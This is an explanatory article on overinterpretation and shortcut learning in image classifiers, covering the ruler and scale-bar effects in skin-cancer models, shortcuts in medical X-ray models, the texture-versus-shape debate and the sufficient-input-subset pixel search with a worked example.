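# Overinterpretation in image classifiers: reliance on features people consider irrelevant, and how attackers exploit it

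## What it means for an image classifier to overinterpret

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "traffic light". Overinterpretation is a fault in which the classifier reaches a confident decision from parts of the picture that contain no feature a person would find meaningful for the class. The decision may well be correct, because photographs in a dataset often share incidental properties, such as the surface an object stands on. A classifier that picks up such a property can name the object in most pictures from that dataset without using the object itself. It becomes unreliable when the pictures come from somewhere else, or when someone arranges the incidental property on purpose. The best-known example comes from dermatology and predates the term.

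### The ruler in the skin-cancer photographs

In 2017 a Stanford University group reported in *Nature* that its classifier, trained on about 129,000 photographs of skin lesions, had matched board-certified dermatologists at recognising malignant ones. Later that year Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist in the group, told The Daily Beast that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only when it worries them, so photographs with a ruler showed cancers more often than photographs without one.

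In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page journal comment on two letters, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) wrote that their algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". They listed rulers, pen markings, blur and camera angle as examples of the variation that training has to take into account. In that passage, they don't say how large the effect was or how they noticed it.

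Retellings of the ruler story make stronger claims. In one that the blogger Alex quotes in *AI and the ruler* (2023), saliency methods (techniques that score each pixel by its estimated influence on the output) showed that the ruler was the most influential thing in the picture. The passage by Narla and colleagues supports neither the claim that saliency methods were used nor the claim that the ruler mattered most. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), who introduced the term overinterpretation, also overstate the story slightly in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They cite the interview with Novoa and write that the classifier "was found to base decisions upon presence of rulers", which presents a tendency as the basis for the classifier's decisions.

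There are other reasons to be cautious about the ruler claim. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web essay on a similar and probably invented story about a network trained to spot tanks, the *Nature* article does not mention the ruler problem. It is also unclear whether relying on rulers would hurt the classifier in a clinic, since dermatologists will presumably go on measuring the lesions that worry them. Outsiders could not settle the matter because, as *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out, the Stanford group had not released its images.

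Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested this effect directly on a different classifier in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021). The classifier was a commercial product with market approval, trained by its developers on more than 150,000 images. The researchers gave it magnified images of 130 pigmented lesions, 107 of them harmless moles and 23 of them melanomas, then repeated the test six times, each time with a different manufacturer's scale bar digitally added. Without a bar, the classifier correctly cleared 87.9% of the moles (94 of 107). With four of the six bars, it cleared between 43.9% and none of them, so in the worst case it classified every harmless mole as cancer. The share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly. Because the lesions were the same in every set, the bars alone explain the difference, and they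 pushed the diagnosis toward cancer, as Novoa had described. The Stanford anecdote is weak evidence, but the effect it describes is real and, in at least one product, very large.

### Pixels, classes and confidence

The Stanford classifier and the commercial one are both convolutional neural networks, the kind of program used in most research into overinterpretation. The network receives a picture as a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The first layers slide small filters across the grid, and each filter gives a high value wherever a simple local pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers combine those values to detect larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer turns the result into one probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the network's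 confidence, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

Training automatically and gradually adjusts the numbers inside the filters to raise the probability of the correct label on a set of labelled pictures. No step specifies which part of a picture should count. If rulers tend to appear in the training pictures of cancer, a filter that responds to evenly spaced tick marks reduces the error, just as a filter for ragged lesion borders does.

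Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set of pictures they kept out of training. They usually make the two sets by splitting one collection at random, so both share the peculiarities of their source. Pictures from another source, or altered so heavily that they no longer resemble the collection, count as out-of-distribution.

Researchers often use two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including airplane, bird and ship, and each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels in all. The version of ImageNet that researchers use most often has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs at much higher resolution. For years, computer-vision researchers judged a new classifier largely by its accuracy on one of these datasets.

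### The definition

At the 2021 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, Carter and colleagues defined overinterpretation as finding "strong class-evidence" in parts of an image that contain "no semantically salient features". Class-evidence is whatever raises the probability of a class. A semantically salient feature is one that means something to a person trying to name the object, such as an airplane's wing or a bird's beak.

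The definition has a part about the network and a part about people, and each part needs its own test. To test the part about the network, Carter and colleagues search for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence above a chosen threshold when they blank out everything else. To test the part about people, they ask volunteers to name the object from the remaining pixels. In their experiments, they also require the patterns to predict the labels of test images, which the short definition omits. This condition distinguishes a meaningless speck that happens to sway the network in one picture from a kind of speck that predicts "ship" across thousands of unseen pictures and is therefore a property of the dataset.

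Carter and colleagues' most vivid examples come from Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels that were enough for the network to reach 90% confidence lay mostly on the outline of the plate and on the table around it. In a photograph of a giant panda, they included bamboo. For a traffic light and a street sign, they were pixels of sky. Carter and colleagues infer that such a network might do badly on other round objects on tables, and that developers of self-driving cars should check their systems for the same fault, although the researchers did not test a car.

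These pictures show that the sky was enough for the network to answer "traffic light" once the rest had been blanked out. The traffic light itself may still have mattered, because a network can have several sets of pixels in one photograph that would each suffice. MIT EECS's own article, *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, overstates this result when it says the network classified traffic lights by the sky "irrespective of what else was in the image". To support that claim, the researchers would have had to keep the sky and put other objects beneath it.

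### Overfitting, adversarial examples and shortcuts

Overfitting, the oldest of the related faults, occurs when a classifier in effect memorises its training pictures, including their accidental details. It shows up as worse performance on the test set. Overinterpretation doesn't show up this way. A classifier that relies on the link between sky and traffic lights can score very well, because that link holds in the test pictures too.

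Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong. Researchers have also generated images from scratch that look like noise or abstract patterns but that classifiers label with confidence. Both methods add information that was not in the dataset. Carter and colleagues stress that the pixels they keep come from ordinary photographs and retain their original colours, so the misleading signal was already there. This is true of the kept pixels, but blanking out the rest changes the picture drastically. Training a network to withstand adversarial examples does not necessarily prevent overinterpretation, since the same researchers also found signs of it in a network that others had trained this way.

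Shortcut learning is a wider category, and its border with overinterpretation is less tidy. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They sort the features a classifier might use by how far each will carry it:

- An uninformative feature does not even separate the classes in the training set.
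- An overfitting feature works on the training pictures and fails on the test pictures.
- A shortcut feature works on both and fails on out-of-distribution pictures.
- An intended feature works on all of them.

A network can use grass as a shortcut for recognizing cows. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so the network can label them correctly by the grass, but this fails when a cow is on a beach. A more serious case is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that the hospital placed in the picture, and it combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

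A classifier takes a shortcut when it learns a rule that fails under new conditions, and it overinterprets when it relies on pixels that people can't make sense of. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Standard networks will label a cat as an elephant if an experimenter gives it the texture of elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues count this as a shortcut failure, but wrinkled grey skin is a meaningful feature of elephants, so it is hard to call the error overinterpretation. Conversely, a pattern that no person can read might hold in photographs from every source. A network that relied on it would be overinterpreting by Carter and colleagues' definition without taking a shortcut.

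### Three ways for a feature to be irrelevant

Everything in the definition hangs on what a person would find meaningful, and people have quite different reasons for dismissing a feature.

People can easily see some of these features but consider them irrelevant. Examples include the ruler, the scale bars, the metal token, and the copyright watermark by which one classifier recognised horses. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, that classifier was an older type of model, though the story is often told about neural networks. The convolutional network in the same comparison used the right parts of the horse, although it may have recognised airplanes by the sky behind them. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a project in which his student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. They photographed one class at a time, and bubbles formed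 in different patterns on different days. The classifier performed surprisingly well by using the bubbles to tell the classes apart.

Geirhos and colleagues clearly include such cases. Carter and colleagues are less consistent. They introduce overinterpretation with the ruler, but they distinguish their findings from earlier work on source tags and artificial padding because people can interpret those cues, whereas the patterns they found are "semantically meaningless to humans". The ruler should count under the wording of the definition, since it is not a feature of a malignant lesion, and that reading is more useful. The ruler can still be informative, because its presence shows that a dermatologist was worried about the lesion. It becomes worthless when the classifier is supposed to assess the lesion independently of the dermatologist, and misleading when a patient lays a ruler beside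 a harmless mole.

Reliance on context is harder to dismiss, because people use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings. But people's answers suffer much less than a classifier's when those surroundings are missing. Bamboo is a sensible hint that a panda may be near, and someone who saw only the bamboo might well guess "panda", though hardly with 90% certainty. Carter and colleagues acknowledge a similar effect in their own volunteers, who did somewhat better than chance on mostly blank pictures, presumably because blue suggests sky and sky suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird. It is therefore an exaggeration to call the panda result nonsensical, but the network is too confident given only a hint. Under the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, context is a shortcut whenever the classifier fails without it. Carter and colleagues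 distinguish their work from earlier studies of object context because their subsets are sparse and unmodified, but plate, bamboo and sky are all context.

Classifiers can also rely on patterns that people cannot read at all. The pixels that suffice for a CIFAR-10 network to classify an image are typically scattered dots that resemble nothing to a person. On average, they make up less than a twentieth of the picture, or about fifty pixels. Geirhos and colleagues count a related kind, fine high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to the eye, among the possible shortcuts. Unreadable patterns are the central case for Carter and colleagues, whose definition and comparison with earlier work both clearly cover them.

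The three kinds need different remedies. Someone who knows about the rulers can crop them out, and someone who knows about the grass can photograph cows on beaches. People can't find and remove the unreadable kind by looking through a dataset, because they can't see it. Finding it takes an experiment on the classifier.

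## Why good test accuracy does not show which features a model uses

Training lowers the average loss over the training pictures. The loss is larger when the network gives the correct label less probability, so using any property that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether the property belongs to the object or to the place where it was photographed. Using the same properties also raises accuracy on held-out pictures from the same source.

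### Cows, camels and what they stand on

Suppose a dataset holds equal numbers of cows and camels. In both the training and test sets, 95% of the pictures show a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and the other 5% show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. One rule uses only the animal's shape and is right 95% of the time. Its errors come from pictures where the animal is far away or half hidden. Another rule ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. It is also right 95% of the time, so test accuracy does not show which rule a model uses.

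Changing the backgrounds can show which rule a model uses. If someone pastes the animals onto grass or sand at random, the background rule's accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance. If every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, it drops to 0%. The shape rule's accuracy stays at 95% in both cases.

A real network can use both cues. Suppose the rules make their mistakes independently. They then agree on 90.5% of the pictures, and 99.7% of those shared answers are right. A network that uses both cues can assign a high probability to its answer on those pictures and equal probabilities to both answers on the rest. Its accuracy is still 95%, because it is right only half the time when the cues conflict. But with the usual logarithmic loss for classifiers, its average loss is about 0.08, against 0.20 for a network that uses only one cue. Even a network that already recognises the animals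 can therefore lower its loss by also using the background, without changing its test accuracy.

| Rule | Ordinary test set | Random backgrounds | Opposite backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Both, weighted equally | 95% | 72.5% | 47.5% |

The percentages are invented, but the problem occurs in real networks. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) cites work by Beery and colleagues in which deep networks failed to recognise cows in pictures without grass.

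### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data. A network that used only the object would then score as well as any other, but the procedure doesn't ensure that training will produce it. They separate this from a more familiar problem, in which the best-scoring network has to use the wrong cue. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw in ink around lesions they have judged cancerous. If their judgment rests on things the photograph doesn't show, a network that ignored the ink would score worse.

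Networks trained in the same way can have different faults, which suggests that the data alone does not determine which cues they use. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the network's starting values. On the ordinary test pictures, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures did not clearly predict its score on the pixelated ones.

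The copies also differed more on ordinary pictures than you would expect from their scores. On average, two copies gave different answers to 16% of the ImageNet test pictures and 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Much of the disagreement on ObjectNet may be between different wrong answers, since the copies were right on only 26% of its pictures. A larger kind of network, first trained on some 300 million other pictures, did better, but pairs still differed more on ObjectNet (25%) than on ImageNet (6%).

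These figures show that two networks with the same architecture, training data and test score can behave differently on unfamiliar pictures, but they don't identify the features that any copy used. Varying the seed is also a small change, and it produces only some of the networks that would have scored equally well.

### What networks learn first

Chance is only part of the explanation, because training also favours some features over others. Researchers had often credited the good performance of neural networks to a "simplicity bias", a tendency of standard training to find simple models, without saying exactly what counted as simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined simplicity and showed that the bias can do harm. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary needs to separate two classes using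 that feature. If one class always has high values and the other low ones, a single straight cut is enough, which is the simplest case. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the feature, the boundary needs six pieces.

Shah and colleagues made a set of images by joining two small pictures into one. The first class paired a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, and the second paired a handwritten one with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to sort the images almost perfectly. One network trained on the vehicle photographs alone got 95.4% right. They then trained four well-known convolutional networks on the joined images. When they replaced the digits at random, the networks' outputs were no longer related to the label. When they replaced the vehicles instead, the outputs hardly changed, and the networks were as confident about a zero with a truck as about a zero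 with a car.

A preference for simple features can even lower accuracy. Shah and colleagues trained small networks on purely numerical data with one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and many seven-band features that were right every time. The networks relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on the test set. The same networks learned the other features and reached 100% only when the simple one was removed.

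These are extreme results from datasets built to produce them, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that such work relies on partly artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature", and it is easier to define one in a dataset the researchers built themselves. In October 2026, *Sometimes less is more* noted that researchers still did not agree on what "simple" means.

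Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, describe each feature by its predictivity, the share of examples in which it indicates the right label, and its availability, how easily a network can extract and use it. In their image experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each was a clue to the label. When both clues were right 90% of the time, the network relied more on the larger shape. When the circle's availability, set by its size, was four times the square's, the network relied on the circle more than it should have, even when the circle was the less reliable clue. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks rely on them so readily.

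Hermann and colleagues also analysed the trade-off mathematically for a simplified network with one hidden layer. If the layer is linear, meaning that it only adds and scales its inputs, availability makes no difference. If it uses the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a* × *μ*. Here *a* is the scale on which the feature appears in the input, and *μ* is a number that rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable of these two features once its scale is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other's. The proof rests on several approximations, and the difference first appears in a ninth-order derivative, so the result shows the direction of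 the bias but is little guide to its size in a real network.

Availability would be a circular explanation if it just meant that a network uses a feature more than its predictivity warrants. Hermann and colleagues avoid this by changing a property first and then measuring the effect. They trained networks to classify birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the bird itself a 99% reliable guide to the label. The networks relied on the background far more than an ideal statistical classifier would have. When the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background, accuracy rose on the pictures where bird and background conflicted. Availability and predictivity are still hard to separate in practice. In the experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability increased when its correlation with the true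 label did.

### The dispute over texture and shape

Researchers have long debated how much ImageNet networks rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of a different class, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time.

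The same paper shows that a model can reach fairly high accuracy on ImageNet with little information about an object's shape. The researchers modified a ResNet-50 so that it could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to show the outline of an animal. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70.0% of the test pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a standard ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with the textures of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. This raised its share of shape choices from 22% to 81%. The preference for texture therefore depends heavily on the training data and is not a fixed property of the architecture.

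In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raised three objections to the test. First, the repainted textures also carried colours and bits of outline. Second, the textures covered the whole image, including the background, so the networks received more texture than shape. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) independently supports the second objection. It reports that the networks' shape scores went up when texture was removed from the background alone.

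Burgert and colleagues argue that it is more useful to measure how much a network needs each cue in an ordinary picture than to test which cue it follows when two conflict. They took 800 ImageNet pictures and weakened one cue at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away, and 83% when the picture was cut into a 3-by-3 grid and the squares shuffled. It kept only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which breaks up the parts of an object as well as its outline, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the contours of individual parts. A ResNet-50 trained by a modern recipe depended on it much less, keeping 62% with the 6-by-6 grid. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

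*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison also has a weakness. Shuffling 36 squares may destroy more information than smoothing does, so accuracy would fall further whatever the network relied on. Jiang and colleagues used a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements to estimate how much harder each alteration made the categories to tell apart, then compared alterations that did similar damage. In these comparisons, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending the picture out of shape, which again suggests reliance on texture. But blurring softens outlines too. Burgert and colleagues found that this kind of blur preserved about two-thirds of the shape information, compared with four-fifths for the edge-preserving filter they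 had used.

A third group, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), questioned the original images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the images, and the participants often disagreed about the textures. They also object to reporting only a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original images but 0.49, or almost no preference, on the group's own cleaner images. Some of that balance may come from the choice of classes, since the group picked ten that people know by shape and ten that people know by texture.

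The original test probably exaggerates the preference for texture, and researchers still disagree about how much these networks need texture in ordinary photographs. They disagree partly about where texture ends and small-scale shape begins. They have known ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet throughout, but it has not helped settle the question.

### Diagnosing skin cancer without the lesion

In medicine, researchers have tested whether classifiers rely on irrelevant features by removing the relevant part of the image. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) used 2,594 magnified images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection from several clinics, and 872 from a teaching atlas. They first blacked out the inside of each lesion, then covered the whole lesion with a black box, which hid its border. Finally, they enlarged the box until it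 normally covered about 70% of the image, to hide the lesion's size as well. They trained and tested a separate network on each version.

They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 50%, and so did a control network that saw only black images. The follow-up paper by Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, lists the exact scores:

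| What the network saw | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Lesion blacked out | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| Lesion under a box | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 71.1% | 71.5% |

The 2019 paper compares these scores with an AUC of 67% for 157 German dermatologists, who saw the lesions in full. This comparison is rough because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images. The comparison with the all-black control is more informative, and leaves little doubt that the edges of these pictures contain information about the diagnosis.

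It is less clear that an ordinary skin-cancer network uses that information. The networks that did well without the lesion had been trained without it, so they could learn only from what remained. Another test in the 2020 paper comes closer to an answer. The researchers kept the lesion and replaced everything around it with the average of the training images, and the AUC on ISIC fell from 86.3% to 81.5%. The surroundings therefore added only about five points when the lesion was also visible, even though they were enough for 71.1% on their own.

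When the researchers combined the averaged surroundings with the large box, the AUC was still 59.8%. Those pictures contained almost nothing except the box, so the model presumably got some information from the box's position, and from its size in the cases where a big lesion needed a bigger box. The same cues may have contributed to the 71.1% result.

Bissoto and colleagues then looked for the cause by manually checking both collections for seven kinds of artefact: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, ink, skin patches and rulers. None correlated more than modestly with the diagnosis. The networks may have combined many weak hints, but Bissoto and colleagues think the main cause is more likely something people cannot see, such as small differences in equipment or procedure between clinics.

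### X-rays and tests at other hospitals

An external test uses pictures from a source that contributed nothing to training. Zech and colleagues (2018) used such tests to expose the weakness of pneumonia networks like the one that recognised hospitals by a metal token. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, DeGrave and colleagues (2021) later showed that networks for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays could exploit confounding factors, which accompany the diagnosis in the collected data but are not signs of the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* also describes networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Drains treat that condition, so such a network does best on patients who have already been diagnosed.

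Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans, and according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* it did so with moderate accuracy. Diet varies with age, sex, background and region, and X-rays can carry traces of all of these, as well as of the clinic and the machine, so the network may have picked up a real but indirect association. The article therefore goes too far when it treats the task as one that should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. It would be a mistake to conclude that eating beans changes the knee, but the accuracy figure alone does not rule that out.

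When accuracy falls in an external test, at least one feature the network relied on does not carry over to the new source, but the fall alone does not show which. If the cow-and-camel classifier scores 80% on photographs from another country, the reason may be that only 80% of the backgrounds there match the animals. Or the animals may be further from the camera, and a network that used only shape might have done no better. Hospitals likewise differ in their machines, their patients and how advanced the disease tends to be.

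A steady score across two sources does not show that a model uses relevant features either, because the two can share the same irrelevant cue. The clearest example is the network trained on boxed skin images from ISIC. With 70% of the picture covered, it did as well on the atlas as on ISIC itself. Someone who saw only the two scores, 71.1% and 71.5%, might have thought the network had learned something about skin cancer. In their article on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues recommend that researchers not credit a network with a high-level ability as long as a shortcut would explain its results.

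To find out which cue a model uses, researchers have to change one cue and keep the rest of the image the same, as Winkler and colleagues did with their scale bars. Researchers used *RoentMod*, a program that edits chest X-rays, to add a single synthetic disease to scans from healthy patients, then ran existing networks on both versions. The networks often raised their estimates for other diseases as well. Some of this increase may be reasonable, since certain lung diseases occur together, and an editing program can also change more than its users intend. Covering parts of the image has limits too. *Mask of Truth* used masking and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The scores for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye showed no such evidence, but a network can use the right part of an image and still rely on the wrong feature there.

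Underspecification also makes testing harder, because retrained copies of a model can behave differently on new kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had confidence levels that were almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but clearly different in reliability on the new one. A clinic that tests one copy on its own camera therefore has to repeat the test if the developer retrains the network, even with the same data and settings.

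## How to find the pixels that are enough for a decision

Carter, Mueller and colleagues introduced the pixel search that work on overinterpretation relies on in *What made you do this?* (2019). Their term for a small set of pixels that is enough for the decision is "sufficient input subset" (SIS).

Take an image x with p pixels, and let f(x) be the network's confidence in the class it predicts. For any set of pixels S, let x_S be a copy of the image in which the pixels in S keep their colours and every other pixel takes a fixed, uninformative value called the baseline. Replacing pixels in this way is called masking. Given a threshold τ, such as 0.9, S is an SIS if it meets two conditions:

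- f(x_S) ≥ τ, so the pixels in S are enough.
- No smaller set taken from within S also reaches τ, so S is minimal.

A minimal set is no longer sufficient if you remove any of its pixels, but another part of the image may contain a smaller sufficient set.

### The backward search

Nobody can test every set, even for a CIFAR-10 image, whose 1,024 pixels form about 10^308 different sets. Carter and colleagues use three short procedures instead:

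1. BackSelect ranks the pixels. It masks each remaining pixel in turn, runs the network and puts the pixel back. It then permanently masks the pixel whose absence leaves the confidence highest, and repeats the whole step until no pixels remain.
2. FindSIS starts from the fully masked image and restores pixels in reverse order, so the last pixel that BackSelect masked comes back first. It stops as soon as the confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels are the SIS.
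3. SIScollection masks that SIS for good and runs the other two procedures on the remaining pixels, which may yield a second SIS. It stops when all the leftover pixels together no longer reach τ.

An image with four pixels, A to D, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the classifier is a logistic model. It adds one contribution from each pixel to a constant, the intercept, then converts the total, the logit, into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The contributions are 3 from A, 2 from B, 0.5 from C and −1 from D. The intercept is −1, and a masked pixel contributes nothing. The full image has a logit of 3.5 and a confidence of 0.971. The threshold is a confidence of 0.9, or a logit of about 2.2.

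BackSelect first tries all four pixels. The logit would be 0.5 without A, 1.5 without B, 3 without C and 4.5 without D, so it masks D. It then continues in the same way:

| Pixels left | Logit | Confidence | Masked next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3.5 | 0.971 | D |
| A, B, C | 4.5 | 0.989 | C |
| A, B | 4 | 0.982 | B |
| A | 2 | 0.881 | A |
| None | −1 | 0.269 | |

FindSIS reads the table from bottom to top. Confidence is below 0.9 for the blank image and for A alone, but passes 0.9 for A and B together, so FindSIS returns A and B. SIScollection then tries C and D, which give a logit of −1.5 and a confidence of only 0.182, so it stops. The model is more confident with A and B alone (0.982) than with the whole image (0.971) because masking has removed D, the only pixel that counted against the class.

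A and C would also have been enough, with a logit of 2.5 and a confidence of 0.924. SIScollection doesn't return that pair because A already belongs to the first SIS. Carter and colleagues don't allow the sets to overlap, to keep the computation manageable and the list short. A collection can therefore omit sets that would have been enough.

BackSelect has to run until the image is blank because the confidence can recover after it first drops below τ. For one handwritten 9, the full run found a set of pixels with a confidence of 0.704 that was much smaller than the set that stopping at the first drop below 0.7 would have left.

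The direction of the search also matters. Suppose two pixels raise the classifier's confidence only when both are visible. A forward search starts from a blank image and adds the most helpful pixel at each step, but adding either of these pixels alone would not raise the confidence. A backward search starts with both visible, and the confidence falls as soon as it tries masking one of them.

### What the search guarantees

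Carter and colleagues prove two propositions that hold for any model. Proposition 1 is that masking any single pixel of an SIS takes the confidence below τ, and that the SIS is the smallest sufficient set among those BackSelect passed through on its way to the blank image. The first part holds because FindSIS stops at the first set whose confidence reaches τ, so the confidence for the set one pixel smaller was below τ. BackSelect had reached that smaller set by masking the pixel that left the confidence highest, so masking any other pixel would have left it just as low or lower.

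By Proposition 2, masking the entire collection also lowers the confidence below τ, unless the collection covers the whole image. The pixels outside the collection are therefore not enough for the decision.

Neither proposition guarantees the smallest possible set. In another four-pixel image, A and B might be enough together, and so might A, C and D, while no other pair is enough. If masking B lowers the classifier's confidence least, BackSelect masks B first. The only sufficient set left is then A, C and D, so FindSIS returns all three. SIScollection can't find the smaller pair afterwards, because it has already masked A.

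The search can also return a set that doesn't meet the second condition in the definition. Proposition 1 only covers masking one pixel at a time. In some models, masking any one pixel of a set brings the score below τ, but masking two particular pixels together doesn't. Ruling this out would require checking every smaller set. Neither problem arises in a logistic model. When the baseline is the average input and the blank image doesn't reach τ, the first SIS contains the pixels with the largest contributions, and no smaller set reaches τ.

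In their later paper on overinterpretation, Carter and colleagues usually looked for only one sufficient input subset (SIS) per CIFAR-10 image, so their results don't show whether the same image also had one that would make sense to people.

### What replaces the missing pixels

A network can respond to the colour that replaces a masked pixel, even though masking is meant to remove information. Carter and colleagues replace each feature with its average value across the dataset, since an average input shouldn't lead to any remarkable decision. They also considered drawing the replacement at random from other examples, a method called hot-deck imputation. In networks that rated beer reviews, this changed the predictions by about as much as the average did, but it is slower and gives a different result each time. Replacing features with zeros changed predictions more than the average did, which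 suggests that the zeros were more informative.

Software usually subtracts the average colour from an image before it enters the network, so a pixel set to zero after that step has the average colour rather than black. Carter and colleagues mask pixels this way. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) makes the same point about ReX, a search tool described below, which also applies its mask after this step.

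Other researchers try to keep the masked picture closer to a real one. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, blur the masked regions, which removes detail but keeps the rough colours. A blurred sky is still blue, so it could help a network recognise an airplane. Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, study three-dimensional scans and fill each gap with a patch from other scans. They warn that if the replacements are implausible, a test may measure the network's reaction to strange input rather than to the absence of the hidden part. This warning also applies to masked photographs.

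The baseline also determines which decisions the method can explain. If the blank image already reaches τ, the search returns no SIS. Carter and colleagues accept this because such a decision is a kind of default and is hard to attribute to anything in the picture.

### A faster search for large photographs

To rank p pixels, BackSelect runs the network p times, then p − 1 times, and so on, for about p²/2 runs in total. A CIFAR-10 image needs about 525,000 runs, and finding one SIS took Carter and colleagues 30 to 60 seconds. For an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, p is 89,401 and the search needs about 4 billion runs. At 1,000 runs a second, one photograph would take 46 days.

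The alternative, Batched Gradient SIS, saves time in two ways. First, it estimates the effect of masking each pixel instead of trying it. The program keeps a mask M, with a 0 for every visible pixel and a 1 for every masked one, and computes the gradient ∇_M f(x ⊙ (1 − M)), where ⊙ means multiplying each pixel by its own entry in 1 − M. The gradient has one number per pixel, the slope of the confidence as that pixel fades towards the baseline. If the number is high, masking the pixel would probably raise the confidence, or at least lower it very little. One backward pass through the network, which is also used in training, gives all 89,401 numbers at once.

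The second saving is to mask the 100 pixels with the highest numbers together before computing a new gradient. A photograph then needs about 900 gradient evaluations instead of 4 billion runs. FindSIS works as before, except that it restores pixels in the same blocks of 100. The program could process 32 photographs in one or two minutes.

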